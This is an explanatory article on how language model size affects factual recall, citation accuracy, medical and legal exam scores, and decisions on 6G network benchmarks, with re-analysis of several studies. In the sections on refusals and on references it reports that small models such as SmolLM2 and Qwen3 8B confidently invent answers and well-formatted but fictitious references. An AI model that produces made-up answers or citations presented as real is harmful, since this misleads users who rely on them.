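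A simple calculation shows how seven S-curves add up to a straight line. Suppose there are seven kinds of fact, and a model with N parameters correctly answers a share N/(N + M) of the questions of each kind, where M is the size at which models get half of them right. M is 0.2B for the easiest kind and five times larger for each harder kind.

| Model size | Easiest kind | Second | Third | Average of all seven |
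|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2B | 50% | 17% | 4% | 10% |
| 1B | 83% | 50% | 17% | 22% |
| 5B | 96% | 83% | 50% | 36% |
| 25B | 99% | 96% | 83% | 50% |
| 125B | 100% | 99% | 96% | 64% |

Each fivefold increase in parameters adds 12 to 14 points to the average score, although recall of each kind of fact rises steeply over its own range of model sizes. A study that tested only the third kind would correctly report a threshold around 5B parameters, and one that tested all seven would correctly report smooth growth.

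Li's line is therefore straight partly because of how Li built the test. The five reference models of known size have 0.5B, 7.6B, 32B, 235B and about 1,000B parameters, so the tiers are spread fairly evenly along the logarithmic axis, and each counts equally. If most of the questions came from tier 3, the same 93 models' scores would follow an S-curve that is steepest around 10B. The gain of 16 points per tenfold increase in parameters applies only to this mix of questions, and a company that needs facts from one field should expect a different curve.

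### What a fact costs in parameters

A model can add two numbers it has never seen together, but it has to store a museum's founding year because the year cannot be worked out from the name. Storing such a fact takes a minimum amount of information. If about 500 founding years are equally plausible, the minimum is log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.

The best-known experiment on how many bits a parameter can hold is by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models* (this is Yuanzhi Li, not Bojie Li). They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A birth date alone had 67,200 possibilities, or 16 bits, and the attributes together came to roughly 48 bits per person. Because the attributes were random, models had no pattern to exploit, and the researchers could calculate the minimum number of bits a model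 must store to reach a given accuracy. Models trained from scratch on these biographies levelled off at 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes, shapes and kinds of data.

*Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), a re-analysis of Li's test on the forum LessWrong, cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, which Morris and colleagues reached by a different method. At 2 bits per parameter, a 1B model can hold 2 billion bits, or about 220 million founding years at 9 bits each. At 3.6 bits, it can hold about 400 million. These are upper bounds because they assume that the model stores nothing else and uses no bits to tell one museum's name from another's.

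Real models fall far short of these limits, and one reason is too little repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times in varied wording, and with 100 exposures they reached 1 bit. Ordinary web text also competes for the same weights. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were filler, the capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures, but only 1.3-fold at 1,000. Adding a marker before the useful text, much like the name of a trustworthy website, cut the 20-fold loss to twofold. A developer can therefore change how many facts a model of fixed size retains by labelling its training data, which is one reason two 8B models can differ.

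In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models of 20M to 0.5B parameters on real facts, mainly from a table of 10 million companies, and counted how many facts each model could reproduce with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity rose in proportion to model size, and a line fitted to the smallest models correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger. Capacity also rose with the number of passes through the data, up to about 1,000. With fewer than 35 passes, the models memorised almost nothing reliably. Ordinary pre-training usually makes just one pass, so a fact that appears in only a few documents is unlikely to be memorised.

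From a similar experiment on Wikidata, the Fudan University group estimated that storing all of Wikidata's roughly 15 billion facts would take about 1,000B parameters and 100 training passes, or about 67 parameters per fact. At this rate a 1B model would hold 15 million facts, about a fifteenth of the theoretical bound for founding years, though the average Wikidata fact may well need more than 9 bits.

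The same experiments show that models often store facts they could derive. Learning a fact in both directions (from a company to its registration number, and from the number to the company) took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. So did learning the difference between two longitudes that the model had already stored. Facts learned later also overwrote earlier ones, which hurts rare facts most because the training text seldom repeats them.

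Accuracy can grow only with the logarithm of parameter count even if capacity grows in proportion to it. A model with ten times the parameters may store ten times as many facts, but the added facts are rarer, and each further level of obscurity contains far more facts. Tiers 3 and 4 have 200 questions each, regardless of how many facts of that rarity exist. A fact's rarity here depends on how often the training text states it.

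Quantisation can also reduce capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li filled models to the limit with random facts and found no loss at 8 bits per weight, but at 4 bits the capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. A commercial model with spare capacity may lose less, but someone who runs a 4-bit version for its factual knowledge should test that version.

### Weak points of the test

Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker reference model had answered them correctly and a stronger one had not. Such questions are often ambiguous, but dropping them also removed evidence against the idea that larger models know more. Even if size had no effect on the dropped questions, restoring them would lower the slope only from 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameter count to about 13.5. OpenAI published SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, without any such filter, and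 size still accounts for 90% of the variation in developers' published scores on it, though Li could find scores for only ten of the open models.

Refusals are a bigger problem, especially when comparing models of the same size. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 43.8%, and its successor Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.2%. On tier 4 the older model got 36% right and 35% wrong, while the newer one got 26% right and 12% wrong and declined to answer most of the rest. The newer model has probably lost few facts and become more cautious. A refusal earns no more than a wrong answer, so a low score can result from either caution or ignorance.

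For practical use, that difference can matter more than the accuracy score. SmolLM2 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B have nearly the same overall accuracy, 30.1% and 31.8%. On tier 5, where both models answer few questions correctly, SmolLM2 gave a wrong answer to 94% of the questions and Llama to 3%. A Llama user would usually learn that the model had no answer, while a SmolLM2 user would get a made-up one.

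The study also has a single author, and a model graded all the answers. Li estimates the judge's error rate at 0.1% to 0.2% after checking a sample by hand. In a reply to Sturb and LawrenceC, Li said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no review before publication, and admitted knowing it was premature.

Sturb and LawrenceC re-ran the April version and found two serious faults. That version deducted a point for every wrong answer, but its code raised any negative tier score to zero, despite a statement to the contrary in the paper. This floor helped small models most, since they guess most. Sturb and LawrenceC also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions to be ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. Removing the floor lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815. With both faults corrected, the estimated size of GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion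 parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

The revised version no longer deducts points, which makes the floor irrelevant, and it excludes the 89 flagged questions. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters. Li has conceded that an estimate that changes this much with the scoring rule is little evidence of GPT-5.5's size. Estimates for closed models are affected most because they extend the fitted line to sizes where there are hardly any open models. Below 10B, the raw scores of the 25 models of known size visibly rise from tier to tier, even without a fitted line.

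### The densing law and its failure on facts

Small models have improved very quickly on most benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues (2024) expressed this as the densing law, which describes growth in capability density. A model's capability density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by its actual number of parameters. An 8B model that does as well as a 16B reference model has a density of 2. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or 3.5 in a later version of the work, so the parameters needed for a fixed score halve in that time.

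Li tested whether the densing law holds for facts, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Under the law, a new model should match the score of one twice its size released 3.5 months earlier. In this sample, doubling the size is worth about 4.5 points, so accuracy at a fixed size should rise by 1.29 points a month, or more than 15 a year. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. That interval allows for an improvement of up to four points a year, but excludes the rate the densing law predicts.

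Newer models refuse more often and refusals score zero, so growing caution might have hidden a real improvement. The April version deducted points for wrong answers, which made refusing the better choice, and it also showed no gain of the predicted size, with a trend of −0.10 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the April analysis with separate baselines for each developer and each family, without the models that reason before answering, and without the open reference models. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero.

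For models of a fixed size, developers' published scores rose over the same period by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 0.8 points a month on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of these gains may come from benchmark questions leaking into training data, but it is hard to attribute all of them to leaks.

Li argues that reasoning can be packed into fewer weights and facts cannot. A model that has learned a procedure, such as balancing a chemical equation, can apply it to many questions, and better training data can teach the procedure more compactly. A founding year answers only one question and takes up 9 bits however the model is trained. The gains on GPQA fit this account, and so does the small effect of reasoning in writing before answering, which raised recall by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models. Allen-Zhu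 and Li's results still leave room for better training to help with facts, because few models are likely to be near the 2-bit limit. The flat trend suggests that developers have mostly worked on other things. Sturb and LawrenceC add that Xiao and colleagues never meant their law to cover factual recall.

Replacing a small model with a newer one of the same size will therefore probably improve reasoning but leave factual recall about the same. Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, scored 43.8% on Li's test. Qwen3.5 9B, released almost two years later, scored 44.1%, even though it is slightly larger and reasoned before answering. Getting more facts requires a larger model or retrieval.

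### Total or active parameters

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's fit, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in accuracy (R²) and active parameters for 41%, which suggests that total parameters are the better measure of size. Sturb and LawrenceC caution that this gap is partly an artefact, because most of these models have between 10B and 40B active parameters, and a narrow range of sizes lowers R² whatever the true relationship. In the April data, the typical error in estimating a model's size was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters.

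Comparisons within one family give clearer evidence. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 3B active parameters, scored 44.8%, close to the dense Qwen3 32B at 46.6% and above the dense 8B model at 42.2%. Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored 45.2%, compared with 47.0% for the dense Gemma 4 31B and 33.0% for the dense Gemma 3 4B. If active parameters determined recall, both mixture-of-experts models should have scored like dense models of 3B or 4B. Under controlled conditions, Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that models with 32 experts, which used 8.8% of their weights for any one token, stored only 1.3 times fewer facts than dense models of equal total size.

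One exception to the rule is Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, which has 80B total parameters and 13B active but scored 33.1%, about what the fitted line gives for a dense 4B model. Its training or the way it answers may explain the low score. Where the rule holds, a mixture-of-experts model recalls as much as a large model and runs nearly as fast as a small one, if it fits in memory.

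## Citing specialist literature: how size and topic frequency combine

Li's tiers show that rarer facts need larger models, but they do not measure rarity independently, because Li sorted the facts by which models knew them. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) used an independent measure of rarity, the amount of published research on a topic. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. References suit this test because a model cannot work them out by reasoning and anyone can look them up.

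The topics are in six groups of four, each ordered from broad to narrow. The health group, for example, runs from health through infectious disease and malaria prevention to insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria. OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, lists 8.5 million works for the broadest of these and 1,331 for the narrowest. Across all groups, energy has the most works, with 8.6 million, and school dropout prevention in rural areas has the fewest, with 32. The models returned 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested.

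### Scoring a reference

The automatic service SourceVerify searched OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and the registries of DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications), then compared five fields of each citation with the best match. Title and identifier each have a weight of 0.25, authors 0.20, and year and venue (the journal or publisher) 0.15 each. A matching field scores +1, a partial match 0.5 or 0.75, a field the service could not confirm 0, and a contradicted field −1. The calculation excludes fields that the model left out.

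Suppose a model gives the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year, and no identifier. The reference scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60. If only the title is right and the other three fields are wrong, the sum is negative and the reference scores zero. Another model, Kimi K2, then rated each reference's relevance to the topic as 1, 0.5 or 0. The final quality score is the reference's score multiplied by its relevance rating.

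Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so its reliability matters here. The other four authors checked 288 references by hand, leaving out Smith's own ratings, and agreed with the service 94.4% of the time. All 17 disagreements were over real papers that the service had failed to confirm, so it never passed an invented one. Raising negative scores to zero, the kind of floor that distorted the first version of Li's test, seems to do little harm in this case. Smith and colleagues' formula fitted just as well when they replaced the whole score with a yes-or-no check of whether the title belongs to a real paper.

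### The joint formula

They fitted the formula to 16 dense models of 1B to 405B parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the parameter count in billions, S is the number of works that OpenAlex lists for the topic, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula gives these scores:

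| Model size | Topic with 100 works | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 8B | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 14B | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 70B | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405B | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

A topic would need about 39 million works, more than four times as many as energy has, for a typical 14B model to reach 0.5. By this formula, small models are poor sources of references in every field and close to useless in narrow ones.

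Size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in scores across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and topic frequency adds another 18%, for an R² of 0.599. R² is higher within single families, at 0.74 to 0.94, but those values come from fitting a straight line to the average scores of the three to six models in each family, and averaging over topics removes much of the scatter.

In the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight, quality rises by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in parameters (the slope for Llama) and by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in published works. Making a model ten times larger therefore improves quality as much as 0.22/0.08 = 2.8 tenfold increases in published works, or a factor of about 600. Mobile banking has some 18,000 works, so a topic with the same advantage over it would need about 11 million, more than any of the 24 topics has.

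This exchange rate is rough, and the coefficients of the full formula, 1.48 and 0.46, put it nearer 1,650. The slopes also overstate the gains at the bottom of the curve, where most small models are. On a topic with 10,000 works, the full formula gives a gain of only 0.10 for going from 1B to 10B parameters, and only 0.02 for a 1B model if the topic has ten times as much literature.

### Signal and interference

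Smith and colleagues propose that a network stores each concept as a direction in the long list of numbers that passes through its layers. There are far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. When the network reads out one fact, it therefore also picks up traces of others. Two random directions in N dimensions overlap by about 1/√N, so a network with four times as many dimensions has about half the interference.

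A fact that occurs often in the training text leaves a strong signal, and the model recalls it if the signal exceeds the interference. More parameters reduce the interference, so larger models can recall facts with weaker signals. Recall depends on the ratio of signal to interference, and the logarithm of that ratio splits into separate terms for topic frequency and model size. This explanation fits the data, but it rests on three assumptions about how each quantity grows, and the experiment can't test them separately.

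If model size and topic frequency both affect recall, small models should know only the most famous papers. Among the real papers cited by Llama 3.1 models, the median had 2,419 citations for the 8B model and 806 for the 405B model. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) found a similar gradient within GPT-4.1 by checking 100 computer science references by hand. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, and records became nearly perfect at around 1,200 citations. Titles and first authors became accurate at much lower citation counts than venues and page numbers, which is why so many references that look invented are real papers with wrong details.

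In *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), however, a dataset of model answers to questions about language-technology papers, the papers' citation counts were almost the same for correct and hallucinated answers. Both findings may hold, because answering a question about a paper is a different task from reciting its bibliographic record, but citation count clearly does not always predict what a model knows.

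All of this evidence is correlational, since developers change the training data when they change the size. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) controlled both size and data in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained models of 4M to 4B parameters on ordinary text and mixed in an artificial task, such as comparing symbols with a hidden order, at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the task when its examples were rare.

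To see why, they kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the spacing, from one example in every batch to a burst of 100 examples every 100 batches. Wider spacing made learning worse. Small models learned a little from each burst, but updates from ordinary text overwrote it before the next one. In the 20M model, those ordinary updates often ran along the same direction as the task's updates, while in the 1B model the two were almost independent. This interference happens during training, whereas Smith and colleagues place it at recall. The experiment also used small artificial tasks, and nobody has repeated it with references. It is still the best evidence that size and frequency each have a causal effect.

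### The floor: references in the right format

At the bottom of the curve, models still produce neat reference lists, but the contents are mostly invented. These are the average quality scores of three families, without written reasoning:

| Family | Smallest model tested | Next size | Larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 0.08 | 8B: 0.32 | 70B: 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 0.08 | 12B: 0.11 | 27B: 0.22 |
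| Qwen3 | 8B: 0.05 | 14B: 0.23 | 32B: 0.29 |

SourceVerify could confirm 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B produced. Eight of the model's nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and a "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. The model has learned the format of a reference and fills it in with common names.

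Scores rise above the floor between 1B and 8B for Llama and between 8B and 14B for Qwen, while Gemma 3 is barely above it at 12B. Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than Qwen3 32B. Llama's lead is specific to references, because on Li's test of general facts Qwen3 8B did slightly better than Llama 3.1 8B. Perhaps Meta's training text contained more academic papers, but neither Meta nor Alibaba has published enough detail to confirm it. Reasoning before answering doubled Qwen3 8B's score to 0.11 but lowered the scores of the 14B and 32B models.

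Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found the same floor with a different method. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it with an identifier. Ministral 3B invented 98.4% of its references and produced none that the researchers could verify. They could verify 0.9% of the references from Qwen3 8B and 12.9% of those from Qwen3 235B. For every developer with several model sizes in the test, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references.

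Few models decline to answer when they lack the knowledge. In the study by Smith and colleagues, only one of more than 900 combinations of model and topic produced a refusal, partly because the prompt forbade any commentary. The prompt in the biomedical test was not designed to prevent commentary, yet 24 of the 26 models declined less than 3% of the time. A well-formatted reference from a small model is therefore no evidence that the paper exists, and users need to look up every one.

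### Fields with little written about them

Even the best open model in the test did poorly on a topic with little literature. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1,600B parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50,000B parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. Their rounded coefficients give about 33,000B, but both figures are at least 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extrapolation is imprecise, but it suggests that using a larger model is impractical for a field with a few dozen papers, and putting the relevant text into the prompt is far cheaper.

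Thai law is a professional field of this kind, with a large body of statutes and little coverage in most training text. *NitiBench+* (2026) contains 1,670 Thai court cases. Models answer the legal questions that each case raised and cite the sections of law that apply. For the main score, a panel of three language models grades the whole answer from 0 to 10 by the Thai Bar Council's marking rules. A separate diagnostic, citation F1, is 1 if a model cites exactly the sections that the court relied on and 0 if it cites none of them. From memory, four 8B models had a citation F1 between 0.02 and 0.14, although their developers had trained them further on Thai text. Gemma 4 31B had the best F1 from memory among the 13 models in the full test, at 0.30. With the correct sections in the prompt, the 8B models reached 0.67 to 0.71. Their main scores still stayed below 3 out of 10, so missing knowledge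 explained only part of their poor results.

Accuracy also seems to fall more in small models than in large ones when a subject is poorly documented. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, 2026) tested what models know about the spelling, sounds and grammar that primary teachers need, in English and in Kiswahili. Models that need a cloud server averaged 91% on English and 79% on Kiswahili, a gap of 12 points. The 11 models small enough for a phone or tablet averaged 47% and 24%, a gap of 23 points. The two question sets differ, so some of the gap may come from harder Kiswahili questions, but that would not explain why it nearly doubles for small models.

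### Limits of the formula

The number of works in OpenAlex on a topic is only a proxy for how much the training text covers it. The count includes every work with matching words in its title or abstract, so the count for energy includes much of physics. It also measures how many papers exist, but how often the training text mentions each one should matter more. Some of the apparent effect of frequency may arise because a model that must name ten works on health can pick the ten best known out of millions, while a narrow topic leaves it little choice.

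There is little data on small models. Only six of the 16 dense models have 14B parameters or fewer, and they come from three families. The 384 data points are also combinations of the same 16 models and 24 topics, so the fit understates the true uncertainty, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge.

About 40% of the variation remains unexplained, and differences in training are a likely cause. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, though they have the same developer and the same size. At a slope of 0.22 per tenfold increase in parameters, that gap is equivalent to a fivefold difference in size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model, scored 0.14, about the same as Gemma 3 12B. The formula is best read as an average over model families, so a better way to choose between two particular models is to ask both for references in the field concerned.

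### Professional exams: medicine and law

References are also only one kind of specialised knowledge, and an unusually unforgiving one. Medical exams let a model recognise an answer that it could not have produced. Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026), in *Tug of Watts*, ran 13 small models on several such exams, including MedMCQA, which has mostly single-fact questions from Indian entrance exams, and MedQA, which has patient cases from the US licensing exam. Chance level is 25% on both, and because the researchers scored option probabilities, formatting errors play no part. These are the scores in percent before any fine-tuning:

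| Model | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.1 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.0 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.4 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 25.1 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.3 | 45.6 |

On MedMCQA, the Qwen3 models gain about 20 points per tenfold increase in size, with no jump between 0.6B and 14B. Fine-tuning on medical questions added only two to four points to each. Any threshold depends on the chosen pass mark. At 50%, Qwen3 passes between 1.7B and 4B and Llama between 3B and 8B, while Gemma 3 has not passed at 4B. The size at which models beat guessing also varies by family. Gemma 3 1B is at chance on MedQA, while the smaller Qwen3 0.6B is well above it.

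Multiple-choice questions make the accuracy gap between smaller and larger models look smaller than it is. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026, *From Small to Large*) paired a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers and gave them medical questions with and without the answer options. The larger models led by an average of 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 points without them, and the lead grew in all six pairs. Removing the options lowered average accuracy across all 12 models from 82.3% to 50.9%. The pairs are a loose test of size, because two of the larger models have undisclosed parameter counts and one "smaller" model has 284B parameters.

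The same study shows how much a newer training recipe can raise exam scores. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% on MedQA, while Llama 3.1 8B, released 20 months earlier, scored 67.5%. Part of the difference may come from better reasoning about patient cases, and part from familiarity with the questions, which are public. The strongest models in the study could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions when shown only the answer options.

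Some legal tasks hardly depend on model size. In *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026), a set of tests on Ukrainian law, Mistral's 8B model scored 97.5% on one of the simpler tasks and its 675B model scored 97.4%. On a harder task, the 8B model scored 31.4% and the 675B model 35.4%, but Meta's 70B model scored 35 points higher than its 8B model on the same task.

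## Network decisions in 6G-Bench: ten models from 135M to 7B parameters

Recall tests and exams mostly measure what a model has stored. Deployment reasoning also includes cases where the prompt contains the relevant facts and the model only has to decide what to do. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tested ten models of 135M to 7B parameters on 3,722 four-option questions about running a mobile network. Accuracy rose from 22% to 71%. The paper reported a sharp transition between 1B and 1.5B, and recommended models of 1.5B to 3B for hardware at the edge of the network, close to the user. The overall rise is well supported, but the transition depends on the score of one weak model.

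### What the models had to decide

Standards bodies are still defining 6G, the successor to 5G, and aim for commercial service around 2030, so the questions describe simulated networks. Like 5G, 6G uses network slicing, in which an operator divides one physical network into several logical ones for services with different needs. The questions involve low-latency slices for control signals that must arrive quickly and reliably, broadband slices for large volumes of data, and sensor slices for huge numbers of small devices that send little data.

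To set up a slice, the operator must choose where each of the slice's functions runs, how traffic flows between them and whether to accept the request at all. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In *ORION* (2026), a system for automating the job, one language model translates the request into a structured form and another proposes a plan. 6G-Bench is easier in this respect because the model only has to pick one of four plans.

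The missions behind the questions come from *α³-Bench* (2026), in which the same three researchers simulated about 113,000 conversations between a drone and its human operator. The delay (latency), the share of lost data packets, the throughput and the load on nearby servers change during each mission. For *6G-Bench* (2026), they had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro write 10,000 questions about these missions. Each question requires at least four reasoning steps. An automatic filter and a two-week review by human experts reduced the set to 3,722. The questions cover 30 kinds of decision, which the researchers took from the documents of standards bodies and sorted into five groups.

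One published sample question asks whether a drone inspecting a site should run its object detector on board or on a nearby server. The inspection needs a latency of about 10 ms or less, at most 0.1% packet loss and about 100 megabits per second. The current readings of 9 ms, 0.05% and 105 megabits per second meet all three limits, but earlier in the mission the drone briefly dropped to the sensor slice, where latency reached 120 ms and loss 8%. The options are to use the server now, to run the detector on board now, to use the server only if the low-latency slice holds, or to wait a turn for the broadband slice.

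The answer key chooses on-board computation because the network could degrade again within a turn or two. By the benchmark's definition, the right action is the one whose worst case costs least:

a* = arg min over a of [ max over ξ of Σ C(s, a) ]

Here a is an action, ξ is everything uncertain about the next few turns, s is the state of the mission and network, and C is the cost in safety, mission progress and broken service guarantees. The published explanations justify this in words, without calculating any costs. For example, the sample question doesn't give the detector's running time on the drone's own computer, yet the correct option is described as responding in under 10 ms. Some of the "errors" of good models may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the answer key.

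The correct decision can also depend on a single rule in the question. In one sample about the same mission, the right answer is to move an image upload to the broadband slice immediately. In another, set while that upload is waiting, the right answer is to keep the images on the drone, because the question adds a policy of refusing uploads after recent instability. These questions require little specialised knowledge, but a model has to compare a dozen numbers with several limits and notice which rule takes priority.

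### Scores by size

Ferrag and colleagues ran the models without fine-tuning or quantisation. Each prompt contained a definition of the task, a summary of up to 12 turns of the mission, the question and the four options. The model had to reply with a single JSON object, a short piece of structured text, containing the letter of the option it chose. If the reply was not valid JSON, the scoring program searched it for a letter and marked the answer wrong if it found none. For pass@1, each model answered each question once with random sampling turned off.

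| Model | Developer | pass@1 | Distance from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | Hugging Face | 22.4% | −2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 350M | IBM | 37.2% | +1.5 |
| LFM2 350M | Liquid AI | 35.8% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | 37.3% | −10.5 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | IBM | 55.9% | +8.1 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | Liquid AI | 53.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Alibaba | 53.1% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Alibaba | 64.3% | +3.9 |
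| Olmo 3 7B | Allen Institute for AI | 65.2% | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba | 70.7% | +0.5 |

The fitted line is

accuracy = 47.8 + 11.5 × ln(N),

with accuracy in percent and N in billions of parameters. Ferrag and colleagues write the formula with ln(1 + N), but their coefficients match a fit to ln(N). Since ln 2 is 0.69, each doubling of size adds about 8 points, compared with 4.8 points on Li's test of rare facts. Size accounts for 89% of the variation among the ten models. Llama 3.2 1B and Granite 4.0 1B are the two furthest from the line, in opposite directions.

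SmolLM2 135M did slightly worse than chance. On 3,722 questions, random guessing would score between 23.6% and 26.4% in 95% of cases. The model probably gave some replies without a usable answer letter, or often chose letters that were rarely correct.

The second possibility matters because the answer key may be unbalanced. The *6G-Bench* GitHub page shows one sample question for each of the 30 tasks. The right answer is C in 15 of them, B in 12, A in two and D in one, so always answering C would score 50% on the sample. All 30 questions are about the same mission, and the full set may be more even. If the full set is also unbalanced, the three scores of 36% to 37%, from models by three different developers, could partly reflect a preference for certain letters. Rerunning the models with the options shuffled would test this.

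Accuracy rose at different rates in the five groups:

| Group | SmolLM2 135M | Qwen2.5 7B | Gain per doubling | Best larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and policy | 17.4% | 78.2% | 10.7 points | 88.6% |
| Slicing and resources | 25.0% | 69.5% | 7.8 | 80.5% |
| Trust and security | 26.8% | 67.9% | 7.2 | 83.8% |
| Control by AI agents | 20.9% | 68.3% | 8.3 | 85.5% |
| Distributed intelligence | 18.1% | 69.9% | 9.1 | 80.6% |

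The last column comes from the *6G-Bench* paper, which covers models with up to 685B parameters. The intent and policy tasks, the steepest group, involve judging whether a request is feasible and whether it conflicts with the operator's rules. The trust and security tasks, the flattest group, include deciding whether an outside company's software should get access to the drone's data.

Accuracy on trust and security decisions was still rising at 7B, although Ferrag and colleagues suggest that these decisions reach their limit at a smaller size. From Qwen2.5 3B to 7B, it rose 9.8 points, from 58.1% to 67.9%, while intent and policy gained only 3.3. The best model above 7B is 16 points ahead of Qwen2.5 7B on trust and security and 10 points ahead on intent and policy. The average slope for trust and security is low because it uses only the smallest and largest models, so the comparison depends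 heavily on where the smallest one starts. SmolLM2 scored well below chance on intent and policy, which makes the later climb in that group look steeper. If both groups started at 25%, intent and policy would gain 9.3 points per doubling of parameter count and trust and security would gain 7.5.

### The claimed transition between 1B and 1.5B

The evidence for the transition is a comparison of Llama 3.2 1B, at 37.3%, with Qwen2.5 1.5B, at 53.1%. Ferrag and colleagues calculate that the 15.8-point gap is about 14 standard errors, so the choice of questions does not explain it. But the two models come from different developers, so the calculation cannot show whether size or training caused the gap.

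The study's two other models in this range make the comparison much less convincing. Their names are also rounded, so this table gives the actual parameter counts:

| Model | Actual parameters | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 1.17B | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24B | 37.3% |
| Granite 4.0 1B | 1.46B | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.54B | 53.1% |

Liquid AI's model is slightly smaller than Llama and scores almost the same as Qwen. Granite is also smaller than Qwen and beats it by 2.8 points. That lead is about 2.4 standard errors if the questions are independent, but each mission has nearly eight questions on average, so the real margin of error is wider. The three models other than Llama score between 53% and 56%, with no sign of a step. According to the fitted line, going from 1.24B to 1.54B should add about 2.5 points. The best explanation for the other 13 points of the supposed transition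 is that Llama is unusually weak on this test.

Even Llama's score is uncertain. The *6G-Bench* paper, published a month earlier, reports 22.8% for the same model on the same number of questions, 14.5 points lower. Qwen2.5 7B also scored lower there, at 63.2% instead of 70.7%. How researchers run the models, including their serving software or prompt handling, can therefore shift a score by as much as the claimed transition.

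In that earlier run, Llama 3.2 1B correctly answered 5% of the questions about cooperation between AI agents and 45% of those about responding to attacks. Random guessing would score near 25% on both. On each of the seven tasks where the researchers allowed several attempts, Llama's score was the same after one, three and five attempts, which suggests that it repeated its answers. A fixed preference for one answer letter, combined with an uneven answer key, could produce this pattern, as could a fault in reading the model's replies on some tasks.

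Comparing sizes within a family gives a more gradual picture, using the scores from the scaling study and the actual parameter counts:

| Step | Increase in size | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0, 350M to 1B | 4.3-fold | 18.7 points | 8.9 |
| LFM2 350M to LFM2.5 1.2B | 3.3-fold | 17.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 2.0-fold | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B to 7B | 2.5-fold | 6.4 | 4.9 |

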